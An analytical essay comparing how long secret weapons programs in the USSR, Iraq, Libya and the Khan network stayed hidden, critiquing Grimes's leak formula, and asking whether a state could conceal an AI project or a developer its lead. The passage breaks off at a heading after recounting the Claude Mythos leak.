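After rebels overthrew Qaddafi in 2011, Libya's new authorities told the OPCW on 1 November that they had found more suspected chemical weapons, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Libyan chemical weapons stockpile intact* (2011). They announced another cache the following February. The finds included 517 artillery shells, eight aerial bombs and 45 plastic tubes of mustard for use in weapons, according to the Libya Herald's *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (2014).

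In January 2012 an OPCW spokesman said the shells contained no agent (CBS News, *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile*). But the OPCW later described the munitions as filled and counted 1.6 tonnes of mustard inside them (*Libya Completes Destruction of Its Bulk Sulfur Mustard Stockpile*, 2013). The later account is more reliable because by then Libya was preparing to destroy the munitions. The spokesman may have spoken before anyone had opened the shells, or the filled ones may have come mostly from the cache announced in February.

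The new declarations raised Libya's total from about 25 tonnes of mustard to 26.3, so Qaddafi's government had already declared about 95 per cent of it by weight. But all the bombs it had declared were empty, and the undeclared part included the filled weapons.

Tobey calls this cheating, and he is probably right. More than 500 artillery shells would be hard to overlook, and the 2004 declaration mentioned only aerial munitions. Still, no order to hide the shells is publicly known, and a frightened or disorganised military unit might have kept quiet on its own.

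Donald Mahley, who led the American removal work, said the Libyans took his teams wherever they asked to go, usually quickly. But, as in Iraq, inspectors could ask only about places they had some reason to suspect. Libya's openness in 2004 was good evidence that it had decided to disarm, but it could not prove that the list of weapons was complete.

### Thirteen years to destroy the chemicals

Libya didn't start destroying its mustard agent until October 2010. On 8 February 2011, just before the uprising began, a heating unit at the plant failed. By then Libya had destroyed only 54 per cent of its declared mustard, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2011* (2012). The remaining 11.5 tonnes stayed in a desert depot through the civil war, and inspectors found it intact in November 2011.

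With help from Germany, Canada and the United States, Libya finished destroying the bulk mustard in May 2013 and the filled munitions in January 2014. It still had hundreds of tonnes of the chemicals used to make such weapons. In 2016 Libya asked for help removing them because their storage tanks were in poor condition and officials feared that terrorists might seize the chemicals. Prentis (2018) reports that about 500 tonnes went to Germany, where the OPCW verified that the last of the chemicals had been destroyed on 23 November 2017.

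### Ten missing drums of uranium

Most of Libya's uranium concentrate stayed in the country. In July 2004 the IAEA counted 6,367 drums at a store in Sabha, in the south. In March 2023 inspectors visited a site outside the government's control and found that ten drums, containing about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium, were missing (Dawn's *Tons of uranium missing from Libyan site* (2023)).

Forces in eastern Libya soon said they had found the ten drums near the warehouse, although their video showed workers counting 18 (Nuclear Engineering International). IAEA inspectors saw the recovered material on 21 March and confirmed that it was uranium concentrate. A "relatively small amount" was still missing, according to Libya Security Monitor's *IAEA inspectors locate most of the missing uranium in southern Libya* (2023).

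The loss was not very dangerous. The ten drums held about 18 kg of uranium-235, less than the IAEA's threshold for a bomb even if someone could have extracted all of it. Libya had declared this uranium long before, so the loss was a failure to guard known material, unlike the concealment of the mustard shells.

### The three dates

Libya confirmed to the IAEA that its nuclear program had aimed at weapons from the mid-1980s, so the years of concealment can be counted from then. The nuclear dates below are for the enrichment program.

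The chemical program can be dated from 1984, when Libya hired foreign companies to build Rabta. Outsiders had grounds for suspicion by 1987, when Libya reportedly used mustard gas in Chad. The best date for both confirmation and public exposure is 1989, when the United States publicly accused Libya of making chemical weapons at Rabta, although Libya did not admit this until December 2003. No foreign government is known to have suspected that the filled munitions existed before Libya's new authorities reported them in November 2011, almost eight years after Qaddafi had promised to give up all his chemical weapons.

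| | Nuclear program | Years after the mid-1980s | Chemical program | Years after 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicion | late 1990s | about 13 | by 1987 | about 3 |
| Confirmation | 3 October 2003 | about 18 | 1989 | about 5 |
| Public exposure | 19 December 2003 | about 18 | 1989 | about 5 |

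## How the cases compare

Seven secret programs ran for 5 to 19 years before a rival government or an inspectorate had firm proof of them. Iraq in 2003 has no row in the table because it had no program. Figures in brackets are years since the program started.

| Program | Start | First suspicion | Confirmation | Public exposure | People involved | Decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
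| Biopreparat | 1971 | by March 1980 (9) | October 1989 to May 1990 (18–19) | April 1992 (21) | about 40,000 | A senior defector |
| F-117 | November 1978 | 1975 (3 years before the start) | November 1988 at the latest (10) | November 1988 (10) | several thousand | The Pentagon's announcement |
| Iraq, nuclear | late 1981 | by August 1990 (under 9) | June 1991 (9½) | July 1991 (9½) | perhaps 27,000 | Inspectors' photographs of magnets |
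| Iraq, biological | 1985 | by January 1991 (under 6) | February to July 1995 (10) | July 1995 (10) | more than 150 scientists and senior technicians | Missing growth medium |
| Khan's exports | January 1984 | 1989 (5) | early 2000 (16) | February 2004 (20) | unknown | Probably spying inside the network |
| Libya, enrichment | 1995 | late 1990s (under 5) | October 2003 (8) | December 2003 (8) | unknown | Seized centrifuge parts |
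| Libya, chemical | 1984 | by 1987 (3) | 1989 (5) | 1989 (5) | unknown | American intelligence on the Rabta factory |

The median program was suspected after about five years and confirmed after ten. The F-117's ten years run until the aircraft itself was confirmed, but the Pentagon had already confirmed the existence of stealth technology in August 1980.

Suspicion often did little to end a program's secrecy. Khan's exports went unconfirmed for about 11 years after the first reports of them, and Biopreparat for almost ten years after the American assessment of Sverdlovsk. The true gaps may be longer, because in several cases suspicion may have begun earlier than the date used here.

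### Which features went with long concealment?

Seven cases can't prove that any feature keeps a program hidden, but they can show which explanations fit badly.

A program's size explains little about how long it stayed hidden. Biopreparat was the largest program and took the longest to confirm, but Iraq's nuclear and biological programs were both confirmed after about ten years, even though the nuclear program was many times larger. Size mattered more once inspectors were in Iraq. They found the nuclear program's calutrons within two months but needed four years to prove that the biological program existed.

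A large program may also be easier to notice than to measure. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Alex Bollfrass compared how well American, British and German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. Their estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programs, and collecting more information did not seem to make up for this.

Dual-use cover seems to delay proof more than suspicion. Inspectors distrusted Al Hakam from their first visit in September 1991, but its equipment could in fact make animal feed. Nobody had an innocent explanation for the calutron magnets, and Iraq confessed nine days after inspectors photographed them. The two secrets that lasted longest were each hidden behind an activity that outsiders thought they understood. Biopreparat's factories looked like part of a drug industry, and when Khan travelled, officials assumed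 he was buying for Pakistan.

Nuclear energy is the most common dual-use cover for a bomb program, and research on its effect appears to conflict. The political scientist Nicholas Miller finds that having a nuclear energy program makes a parallel weapons program more likely to be detected, while Bollfrass finds that agencies were more likely to mischaracterise programs that produced nuclear energy. They could both be right, because a civilian program attracts inspectors and attention, which makes a weapons program's existence harder to hide. It also gives analysts far more activity to interpret, which helps to hide the weapons program's scale.

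Relying on foreign suppliers did not consistently shorten concealment, even though suppliers keep records the program's owner can't destroy. Libya's chemical factory at Rabta, which foreign companies built, stayed hidden for less time than Al Hakam, which Iraq built without foreign contractors. But Khan's exports depended entirely on foreign firms and stayed unconfirmed for 16 years. Bollfrass also found that estimates of import-heavy programs were typically less accurate, which he calls counterintuitive. A likely reason is that suppliers' records help only investigators who already know which company to ask. UNSCOM got figures on Iraq's growth medium from suppliers and their governments after the war, years after the purchases.

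The effect of a closed society on secrecy is hard to judge because the United States is the only open society in the table. Its trade press reported the stealth fighter before a test aircraft had flown, while Soviet newspapers printed nothing comparable about Biopreparat. But Iraq and Libya were also dictatorships, and their programs stayed hidden no longer than the F-117.

Testing in the open clearly made the F-117 harder to keep secret, because it had to fly and sometimes crashed. This revealed much more about the aircraft's existence than about its design. The nuclear programs offer no evidence on this point because neither Iraq nor Libya got as far as a test. A nuclear test would have been very hard to hide. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), an international network of about 300 stations monitors for sound waves from nuclear explosions and samples the air for particles.

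### Which route of exposure did most?

Insiders did more than any other source to expose these programs, playing a part in three of the seven cases and probably in a fourth. One defector revealed the scale of Biopreparat, another led inspectors to suspect that Iraq was using calutrons, and agents inside Khan's network made it possible to find Libya's shipment. Spying on the network probably also supplied much of the evidence against Khan. Iraq's biological program is the clearest exception, because UNSCOM had largely uncovered it through purchase records before Hussein Kamel defected.

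Insiders rarely exposed a program without other evidence. The engineer who described the calutrons needed reconnaissance photographs to corroborate his account, and the CIA's sources in Khan's network needed the containers at Taranto. UNSCOM also needed two sets of figures, the suppliers' totals for what Iraq had bought and its inspectors' own count of what was left. Pasechnik's account came closest to being enough by itself, though the Sverdlovsk outbreak had already given London and Washington a reason to believe him.

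Investigators need a second source because governments can misjudge insiders. Western governments believed Curveball's invented story about germ trucks without any physical evidence, but discounted Kamel's true statement that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Insiders' claims are easy to invent, so they are most useful when they lead investigators to something they can check.

### A formula for leaks

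It seems obvious that the more people share a secret, the sooner it will get out. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on this, mainly to show that a hoax such as a faked Moon landing would need too many people to last. His formula is

*L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])*

where *L* is the probability that the secret has come out after *t* years, *N* is the number of people keeping it, and *p* is each person's chance of leaking it in a given year. The term *(1 − p)^N* is the chance that nobody leaks in a year, so the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person does. The formula treats this as a constant yearly rate of exposure. The exponential then gives the probability over *t* years, as it does for the decay of a radioactive atom.

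The difficult part is choosing *p*. Grimes estimated it from three scandals that had come out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Scandal | People | Years to exposure | Estimated *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee, an American study that withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
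| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He used the lowest value, which is the most favourable to the people keeping the secret. For 30,000 people over 16 years, a cautious version of Biopreparat, this gives

*L = 1 − exp(−16 × [1 − 0.99999591^30,000]) ≈ 1 − exp(−16 × 0.115) ≈ 0.84*

For Iraq's nuclear program, with 27,000 people over 10 years,

*L = 1 − exp(−10 × [1 − 0.99999591^27,000]) ≈ 1 − exp(−10 × 0.105) ≈ 0.65*

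By this formula, Biopreparat had about one chance in six of staying secret for 16 years, and Iraq's program had about one chance in three of staying secret for ten. Using Biopreparat's full staff of 40,000 and the 18 years before Pasechnik defected raises *L* to about 0.93.

These figures are less informative than they look. Grimes got his *p* by assuming that 30,000 people had an even chance of keeping PRISM secret for six years. The Biopreparat calculation uses the same number of people, so the chance of staying secret halves every six years. Sixteen years is about 2.7 halvings, which leaves a 16 per cent chance. The estimate therefore rests on one American leak and the assumption that Soviet scientists under KGB guard would have been just as likely to talk.

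The number of people is also doubtful. Grimes says that only those who know about the deception should count, and at Vector only 30 of about 4,200 employees had the clearance to know that the work was offensive. The same proportion of 30,000 people would be about 210, which would lower *L* over 16 years from 0.84 to 0.014. But the PRISM figure is also inflated, because it counts the entire staff of the National Security Agency. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that this includes the janitors and that the real number might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. Fewer insiders at the agency would mean a higher *p*. If both counts fell in the same proportion, *L* for Biopreparat would return to about 0.84. Without a proper count of insiders in both programs, the formula can't be used to decide between 0.014 and 0.84.

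People also don't leak independently of one another, although the formula assumes they do. The KGB watched everyone at Biopreparat's institutes, which made all of them less likely to talk. When the Soviet state weakened, talking became easier for all of them. One person's decision to speak can also encourage others to do so or lead to tighter security.

The formula's assumption that any leak ends the secret is perhaps its worst fit with the historical cases. *Defense Daily* reported on a small stealth fighter in 1975, and the CIA received reports of Khan's sales to Iran in 1989. The formula would count both secrets as over by then, but the F-117's shape remained secret until 1988 and Khan went on selling until 2003. The formula also ignores exposure by outsiders. UNSCOM found the gap in Iraq's growth medium without needing anyone in the program to talk.

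### Published criticism of the formula

Critics found a mathematical error within days of the paper's publication. Jonathan Jones, posting in the journal's comments as nmrqip, pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016) that some of the curves for the probability of exposure rose and then fell. This is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. The formula assumes a constant rate of leaks, but Grimes had also used it for groups whose members were dying off. Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published about five weeks after the original paper, replaced the relevant equations with versions that add up the changing risk year by year.

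The error doesn't affect calculations that assume a constant number of people, including the two examples above. But real programs grow, and if Biopreparat had expanded steadily from zero to 30,000 people over the 16 years, the corrected formula would give about 0.61 instead of 0.84.

Another flaw remained after the correction. The square brackets contain a probability, which can't exceed one, so the formula never allows for more than one leak a year on average. Under the formula, a secret known to a million people would still have more than a one-in-three chance of lasting the first year. The 2016 paper finds that 714,000 employees of drug companies could hide a cure for cancer for 3.17 years before the chance of exposure reached 95 per cent. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses almost the same *p* but counts in weeks, and about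 887,000 drug company employees then reach 95 per cent in only 45 weeks. Nearly all of the difference comes from switching from years to weeks, which should not change the answer, and very little from the larger workforce. For programs the size of Biopreparat, the switch has little effect, giving 0.86 instead of 0.84.

The journal's editor, Chris Bauch, defended the paper, arguing that three estimates of *p* were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. The economist Richard Tol replied that three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Tol's argument is stronger when it comes to predicting how long a particular program will stay hidden, because the estimates of *p* differ by a factor of 60. The formula is still useful for showing how quickly small individual risks add up.

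### The programs that are missing

Robbins also complained that Grimes had no data on conspiracies that are still secret. The table of weapons programs has the same gap. If governments had run fourteen such programs and nobody had ever found seven of them, the table would look the same, but its median of ten years to confirmation would badly understate how long secrets last. Nobody knows how many programs are missing. Libya's filled mustard shells came to light only because Qaddafi's government fell, and another government in the same position might have survived and kept its shells secret.

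The choice of cases also creates a bias in the opposite direction. People write books about Biopreparat and Iraq's calutrons because these programs came as a surprise. A program that foreign agencies noticed early seldom appears in a list of great secrets. One example is Pakistan's own enrichment program, which led the United States to cut off aid within about three years of Khan's first purchases. Of the seventeen countries that Bleek lists as having launched a nuclear weapons program, only Iraq and Libya have their own rows in the table.

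Nobody can tell whether these biases cancel out, because the first one can't be measured. Intelligence agencies have done little to address the second. According to *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* (2014), the American agencies had never systematically checked how accurate their estimates were. They had investigated well-known mistakes, but those alone can't show how often an agency is right.

### How often were intelligence agencies right?

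Outside scholars have tried to measure how accurate the estimates were, including the routine ones. Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments, written between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries wanted or would seek nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 per cent proved correct. The Online Appendix for *Learning to Predict Proliferation* gives the results for 199 testable assessments by period. The error counts below are calculated from its percentages.

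| What the assessment said | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| The country was seeking nuclear weapons or would do so | 32 assessments, 18 wrong | 51 assessments, 8 wrong |
| It was not and would not | 11 assessments, 4 wrong | 105 assessments, 13 wrong |

In the late 1950s the analysts mostly raised false alarms, especially about American allies such as Canada, Italy and West Germany. In the 1960s they were much more accurate, and most of their remaining errors were failures to foresee a program. Miller thinks they learned from their early mistakes. New satellites don't explain the improvement well, because they weren't photographing most of the countries where the estimates improved, and a picture of a reactor doesn't show what its owner intends.

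The 80 per cent figure leaves out 54 assessments that used words like "could" or "might" and so could never be wrong. Miller tested judgements about intentions, and correctly forecasting that a country would want a bomb is a much smaller achievement than finding its secret factory. All the assessments date from before the non-proliferation treaty, when most countries had less reason to hide their programs. Miller also checked an estimate from 1974, after the treaty took effect, and found 89 per cent of its testable judgements correct.

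Bollfrass's results are more relevant to hidden programs because he compared estimates of technical progress as well as intent. By his calculations, British and American estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong in half of theirs. He does not give the number of estimates in the article, so it's hard to know how reliable the percentages are. A high score is also easier to get if most of the estimates were about countries that were plainly not building a bomb.

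Bollfrass found that when the agencies made mistakes since the 1960s, they underestimated a program ten times as often as they overestimated one. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American errors, describes a more uneven record, with mistakes in both directions. If Bollfrass is right, the exaggerated estimates of Iraq in 2003 were a rare exception, and a country hiding a real program will usually be further along than its rivals think.

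Agencies can differ greatly in how well they assess the same target. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* covers West and East German assessments of Israel's nuclear program. In 1981 the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, estimated that Israel had enough plutonium for 15 bombs. Four years later it still told a minister it had no proof that Israel had working weapons, although newspapers were reporting them. The East German Stasi did even worse and got much of its information from contacts in the West German government.

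Inspectors with strong legal powers have an excellent record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* examines the strictest widely used system for each of three kinds of agreement: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Russian arsenals, and those banning nuclear tests. None of the three systems has had a known major failure, and they caught the few known attempts at serious cheating. Under weaker earlier systems, inspectors missed some large violations, as the IAEA did in Iraq. The record excludes any violations that remain undiscovered. There have also been few attempts to catch, partly because governments that plan to cheat can refuse the strictest inspections.

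### Knowing and acting

Some programs stayed hidden because nobody had collected the evidence. Before 1991, foreign agencies had apparently never heard of Al Hakam, so better analysis of their files could not have revealed it. The same was largely true of Biopreparat, because no known source before 1989 could describe the whole complex.

In other cases the evidence was available but did not fit what people expected. Western experts overlooked Iraq's purchases for calutrons, which they thought obsolete, and officials who saw Khan as a buyer gave little weight to the 1989 reports that he was selling. An organisation can also have the evidence without the right people seeing it. In January 1961 an American intelligence committee examined why the agencies had been slow to detect Israel's nuclear weapons program. It recommended collecting more information, learning more about countries' motives,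 and sharing more information within the intelligence community.

Better concealment makes no difference when a foreign government already believes the evidence and chooses to wait. The United States knew about Pakistan's enrichment program but aided the country through most of the 1980s because of the war in Afghanistan. It later watched Khan's network for more than three years before acting, and it joined Britain in confronting Moscow about Biopreparat only in private. A state whose program has been discovered can therefore gain years, as Pakistan did, when the government that discovered it has other priorities.

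Sometimes a government knows about a weapons program but has no good way to stop it. Bollfrass points out that American agencies failed to warn of particular North Korean missile and nuclear tests, but had predicted decades earlier that North Korea would be able to hit the American mainland by about 2018. He adds that policymakers who can't solve a problem are tempted to blame bad intelligence. Some famous intelligence failures may owe their reputation partly to this, since it is easier for a minister to claim ignorance than to admit having known and done nothing.

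## Could a whole AI project be hidden?

To keep an AI project's existence secret, a state would have to build advanced systems at sites its rivals did not know about. It would need thousands of specialised chips, cooling, buildings, skilled staff and a large supply of electricity. Most of these needs have counterparts in the old weapons programs, though some are not close.

### How much computing it takes

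Developers train a large AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of chips, which repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers. They measure this work by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Companies usually keep that number secret from competitors, so outsiders have had to estimate it.

In December 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed roughly how much computing it uses to train its Claude models, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the computing behind Claude, according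 to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

An H100, a chip that Nvidia designed for AI, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips in a cluster average 40 per cent of that speed, then

*days of training = operations ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400)*

Performing 10^26 operations would take about 29 days with 100,000 H100s, or nine to ten months with 10,000. A state willing to wait could therefore use a much smaller site than the usual estimates suggest, and an intelligence service that relied on those estimates would look for buildings that are too large.

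backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for any treaty that relies on monitoring computing. In reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest, and discussed a figure of 3 × 10^26 operations for one of those. At that size, 10,000 H100s would take well over two years, and by then rivals might have something better. A project also needs chips for experiments before the final run.

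### Electricity

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate about 150 megawatts. The chips draw 70 of those megawatts, and most of the rest goes to the surrounding servers and network equipment.

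A dedicated power source could supply either amount. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to generate tens of megawatts or more. A state with similar reactors could keep a cluster off the public grid, where a sudden new load might attract attention.

The power needed for a given computation is also falling, because chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. After three years, the computation that took 130 megawatts would take

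*130 ÷ 1.6³ ≈ 32 megawatts*

Better training methods also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year. The table combines the two trends.

| Years of progress | Megawatts for the same computation | Megawatts for an equally capable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 130 |
| 1 | 81 | 27 |
| 2 | 51 | 5.6 |
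| 3 | 32 | 1.2 |

The H100 dates from 2022, so a state with the newest chips already benefits from several years of this progress. But the last column shows only what it takes to match an old model. Rivals' methods improve too, so a state that wants to be ahead of them has to keep up with the computing they use.

Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya had 132 one-megawatt transformers, almost exactly enough to power 100,000 H100s. Analysts who knew of the site still misjudged its purpose. But hardly anyone was looking for calutrons in 1990, whereas every major intelligence service now has reason to look for data centres.

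### What satellites and permits reveal

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably identify data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Satellites may miss smaller sites. Even after three years of progress in chips, a single site doing the work of 100,000 H100s would use about three times the 10-megawatt threshold.

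Outsiders have already found many of the largest sites without secret intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a catalogue for which the research group Epoch AI used building permits, company documents and satellite images to find the sites of about three million leading AI chips, or about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million. The catalogue is a weak test of concealment, because Epoch looked only for big sites that it could confirm from public sources. An intelligence service could find more, but it would also be looking for sites whose owners were trying to hide them.

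The obvious way to avoid detection by satellite is to split the project across several sites. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 data centres, each with 5,000 H100s and drawing about 6 megawatts. The sites would have to exchange data constantly during training, which would make it less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government could easily afford even a 30 per cent increase in cost. By 2024, Google had trained its Gemini models across several data centres, though it used its own fast network and did not need to hide the traffic.

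A state might not need to build anything, because it could put a secret cluster inside an ordinary commercial or government data centre. About 500 data centres worldwide could already draw more than 10 megawatts, and in 2024 over 80 per cent of data centre power went to work other than AI. AI chips are also widely spread. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing.

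A secret AI project could hide inside a civilian industry, much as Biopreparat did. Biopreparat's fermenters could have had an innocent use, and a chip training a secret model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. But the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk made people nearby ill, which a data centre can't do. The nearest equivalent would be a secret model that got onto outside networks and did something noticeable there.

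### Under the sea

Teague and colleagues think a state could hide a data centre on the seabed, where the water would carry away its heat, but they consider the option unattractive. Delivering the power would be easy, since undersea cables already carry far more. But the steel capsules would probably have to come from the few shipyards that can build submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries have. A known fleet of about 60 ships lays undersea cables. Satellites and ship-tracking signals could reveal the construction even if the finished site was nearly invisible.

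Repairs are the bigger problem. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If stoppages rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have about two an hour. For many faults, someone has to unplug a part, clean it and plug it back in.

Teague and colleagues conclude that an AI project would be easier to hide underground or at a site disguised as ordinary industry. Technicians could reach the machines, but the owner would have to keep the technicians from talking.

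### Getting the chips

A state would find it very hard to make the chips in secret. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is currently infeasible. The project would therefore have to buy chips openly and divert them, or smuggle them.

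A covert AI project would leave a large procurement trail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, about thirty times what Libya paid Khan's network for a complete enrichment plant and weapon designs.

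The size of the legal market makes this trail harder to follow. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million or so to China without naming the companies, and about 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. A secret project with 100,000 chips would hold about half a per cent of the world total.

UNSCOM's material balance for growth medium worked because so much of the medium was missing. The chip count is more like the IAEA's accounts at the biggest plutonium plants, where a bomb's worth of plutonium could go unnoticed in the total. But inspectors can count chips one by one, which they can't do with plutonium in solution. Tracking every new chip from the factory would shrink the gap in the count over time, but it would not find chips that a state had hidden before tracking began.

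A state under export controls would need smugglers to get AI chips, and Khan's network is the closest model for this. The chips would probably pass through similar middlemen, each with invoices and shipping papers. But investigators traced Khan's South African supplier backwards from a lathe in Libya, so they already knew the destination. AI chips also have thousands of legitimate buyers, while centrifuge parts have few, so an order for a few hundred chips might not look suspicious.

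Splitting the purchases into small orders would make each one less conspicuous, but it would also involve more sellers, shippers and banks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres use many specialised components besides chips, and the suppliers of those components might reveal a site even if the chips had been smuggled in.

Intelligence officers also have to recognise the evidence. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) lists evasion of export controls among the subjects CIA officers should collect intelligence on. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, fears that officers without training in AI could hear something valuable and never report it.

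### People who could talk

Insiders exposed several of the weapons programs, and they could expose an AI project too. The project would have to recruit from a small group. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number of people worldwide who matter to the most advanced AI development. A foreign intelligence service could watch a group of that size for people who suddenly changed jobs or dropped out of sight. The Soviet Union could hide its bioweapons scientists more easily because it already had a large biology establishment that few foreigners knew well.

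Some AI researchers may also be more willing to talk than weapons scientists were. Mulligan writes that many potential sources have mixed feelings about their work, and that some care much more about AI endangering humanity than about which country wins. A recruiter could appeal to that fear. Scher suggests also offering asylum for the whistleblower's family and rewards like those the American financial regulator pays to whistleblowers, which have totaled more than $2 billion since 2010.

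Meeting these sources would be harder than it was in the 1980s, because cheap cameras and automated face recognition help a security service follow foreign officers. Checking their stories would be harder too. Curveball had little except his own account of the germ trucks, but Mulligan warns that a fabricator can now use AI to produce convincing photographs and documents.

Compartmentation would probably protect part of the secret. A technician who replaces faulty cables does not need to know what the chips are computing. The people designing the model would know, but their number may shrink over time. Scher expects AI systems to do much of AI research within several years, and perhaps eventually all of it. No earlier weapons program could replace its scientists with machines. If an AI project could, it would have far fewer people who might defect. This is the most important way the historical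 record could mislead.

### Would rival governments find it?

Proposals for AI treaties generally assume that governments could find secret sites, at least if they worked together. The draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban clusters larger than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. It relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, sales records, power monitoring and short-notice inspections to locate existing chips. Cankaya (2024) is also fairly optimistic in *Are you secretly training AI?*, arguing that an owner might hide the heat, the power use or the hardware of a large training site but would struggle to hide all three.

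Scher is more doubtful, arguing in a June 2026 paper that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programs, because only the chips and data centres have much of a physical footprint and the research needs relatively few chips. The paper cites a study which found that researchers had used fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations behind two well-known models. Eight H100s use about as much electricity as nine American homes.

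These positions are closer than they look, and Scher was the lead author of both the draft treaty and the later paper. They differ partly on what a rival has to find. A large training run needs thousands of chips in buildings with power and cooling, while a new idea for training needs a few researchers and a machine that would fit in a cupboard. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, as Scher acknowledges, so a project that never used a big cluster would have trouble knowing whether it was ahead.

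Iraq's biological weapons program is the best match for the small, early stage of a hidden AI project because it was cheap and used dual-use equipment. It is a worse match once the project needs a large computing cluster, which would make the project more conspicuous. Iraq's Al Hakam plant could produce germs in bulk without becoming much more conspicuous.

The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips is also far below the roughly 10,000 that satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the limit gets lower, finding hidden computing is the first part of such an agreement to fail. That is a good reason to track chips from the factory, which the draft treaty proposes and which Scher and Thiergart prefer to searching for buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also acknowledges that its methods would work poorly against well-hidden sites with strong security.

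Many of the treaty tools also depend on the suspected state's consent. A state that had signed no treaty would face satellites, spies and intercepted messages, but no inspectors like those who uncovered Iraq's calutrons. Even states that have a right to inspect may not use it. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but Scher notes that none has ever done so.

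Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that countries can probably see each other's AI projects fairly well while the most advanced training takes many thousands of chips, but that this could change. They are probably right about a single new site with 100,000 chips, though rivals might see the building without learning what its chips were doing. A state that already owned the chips and spread them among existing data centres would have a much better chance of hiding a project. It could plausibly keep the project secret for a year or two, which is short compared with the weapons programs but a long time in AI. The greatest risk of exposure would probably come from one of the project's own researchers.

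## Could a known AI developer hide how far ahead it is?

It is public knowledge that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build advanced AI, and roughly where many of their data centres are. Outsiders know much less about the models these companies have trained but not released. A company's AI lead can therefore be a scale secret, as the F-117's shape was after the Pentagon admitted that stealth technology existed. Several such secrets came out in 2026, after being kept for between a month and about a year.

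### How Claude Mythos became public

On 26 March 2026 the magazine Fortune revealed that Anthropic had a new model called Claude Mythos, after the company accidentally left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to the public. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the software behind Anthropic's blog made every uploaded file public unless someone changed the setting. One of the files was a draft announcement describing Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic blamed "human error", closed off the files and confirmed that it was testing the model.

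By then its staff had been using Mythos for a month. In the system card, a technical document published on 7 April, Anthropic dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February. The company published a report on its models' risks the same day, and at least one reader later asked whether the report should have covered Mythos. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

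Anthropic put Mythos-class models on general release on 9 June, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026). That was 105 days after Anthropic's staff first had one.

A month is a low estimate of how long Mythos stayed secret, because Anthropic must have been training it before February. But some customers were already testing it when Fortune published, so people outside the company knew about it. The leak probably did little more than bring forward an announcement that Anthropic had already drafted.

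### How far ahead are unreleased models?

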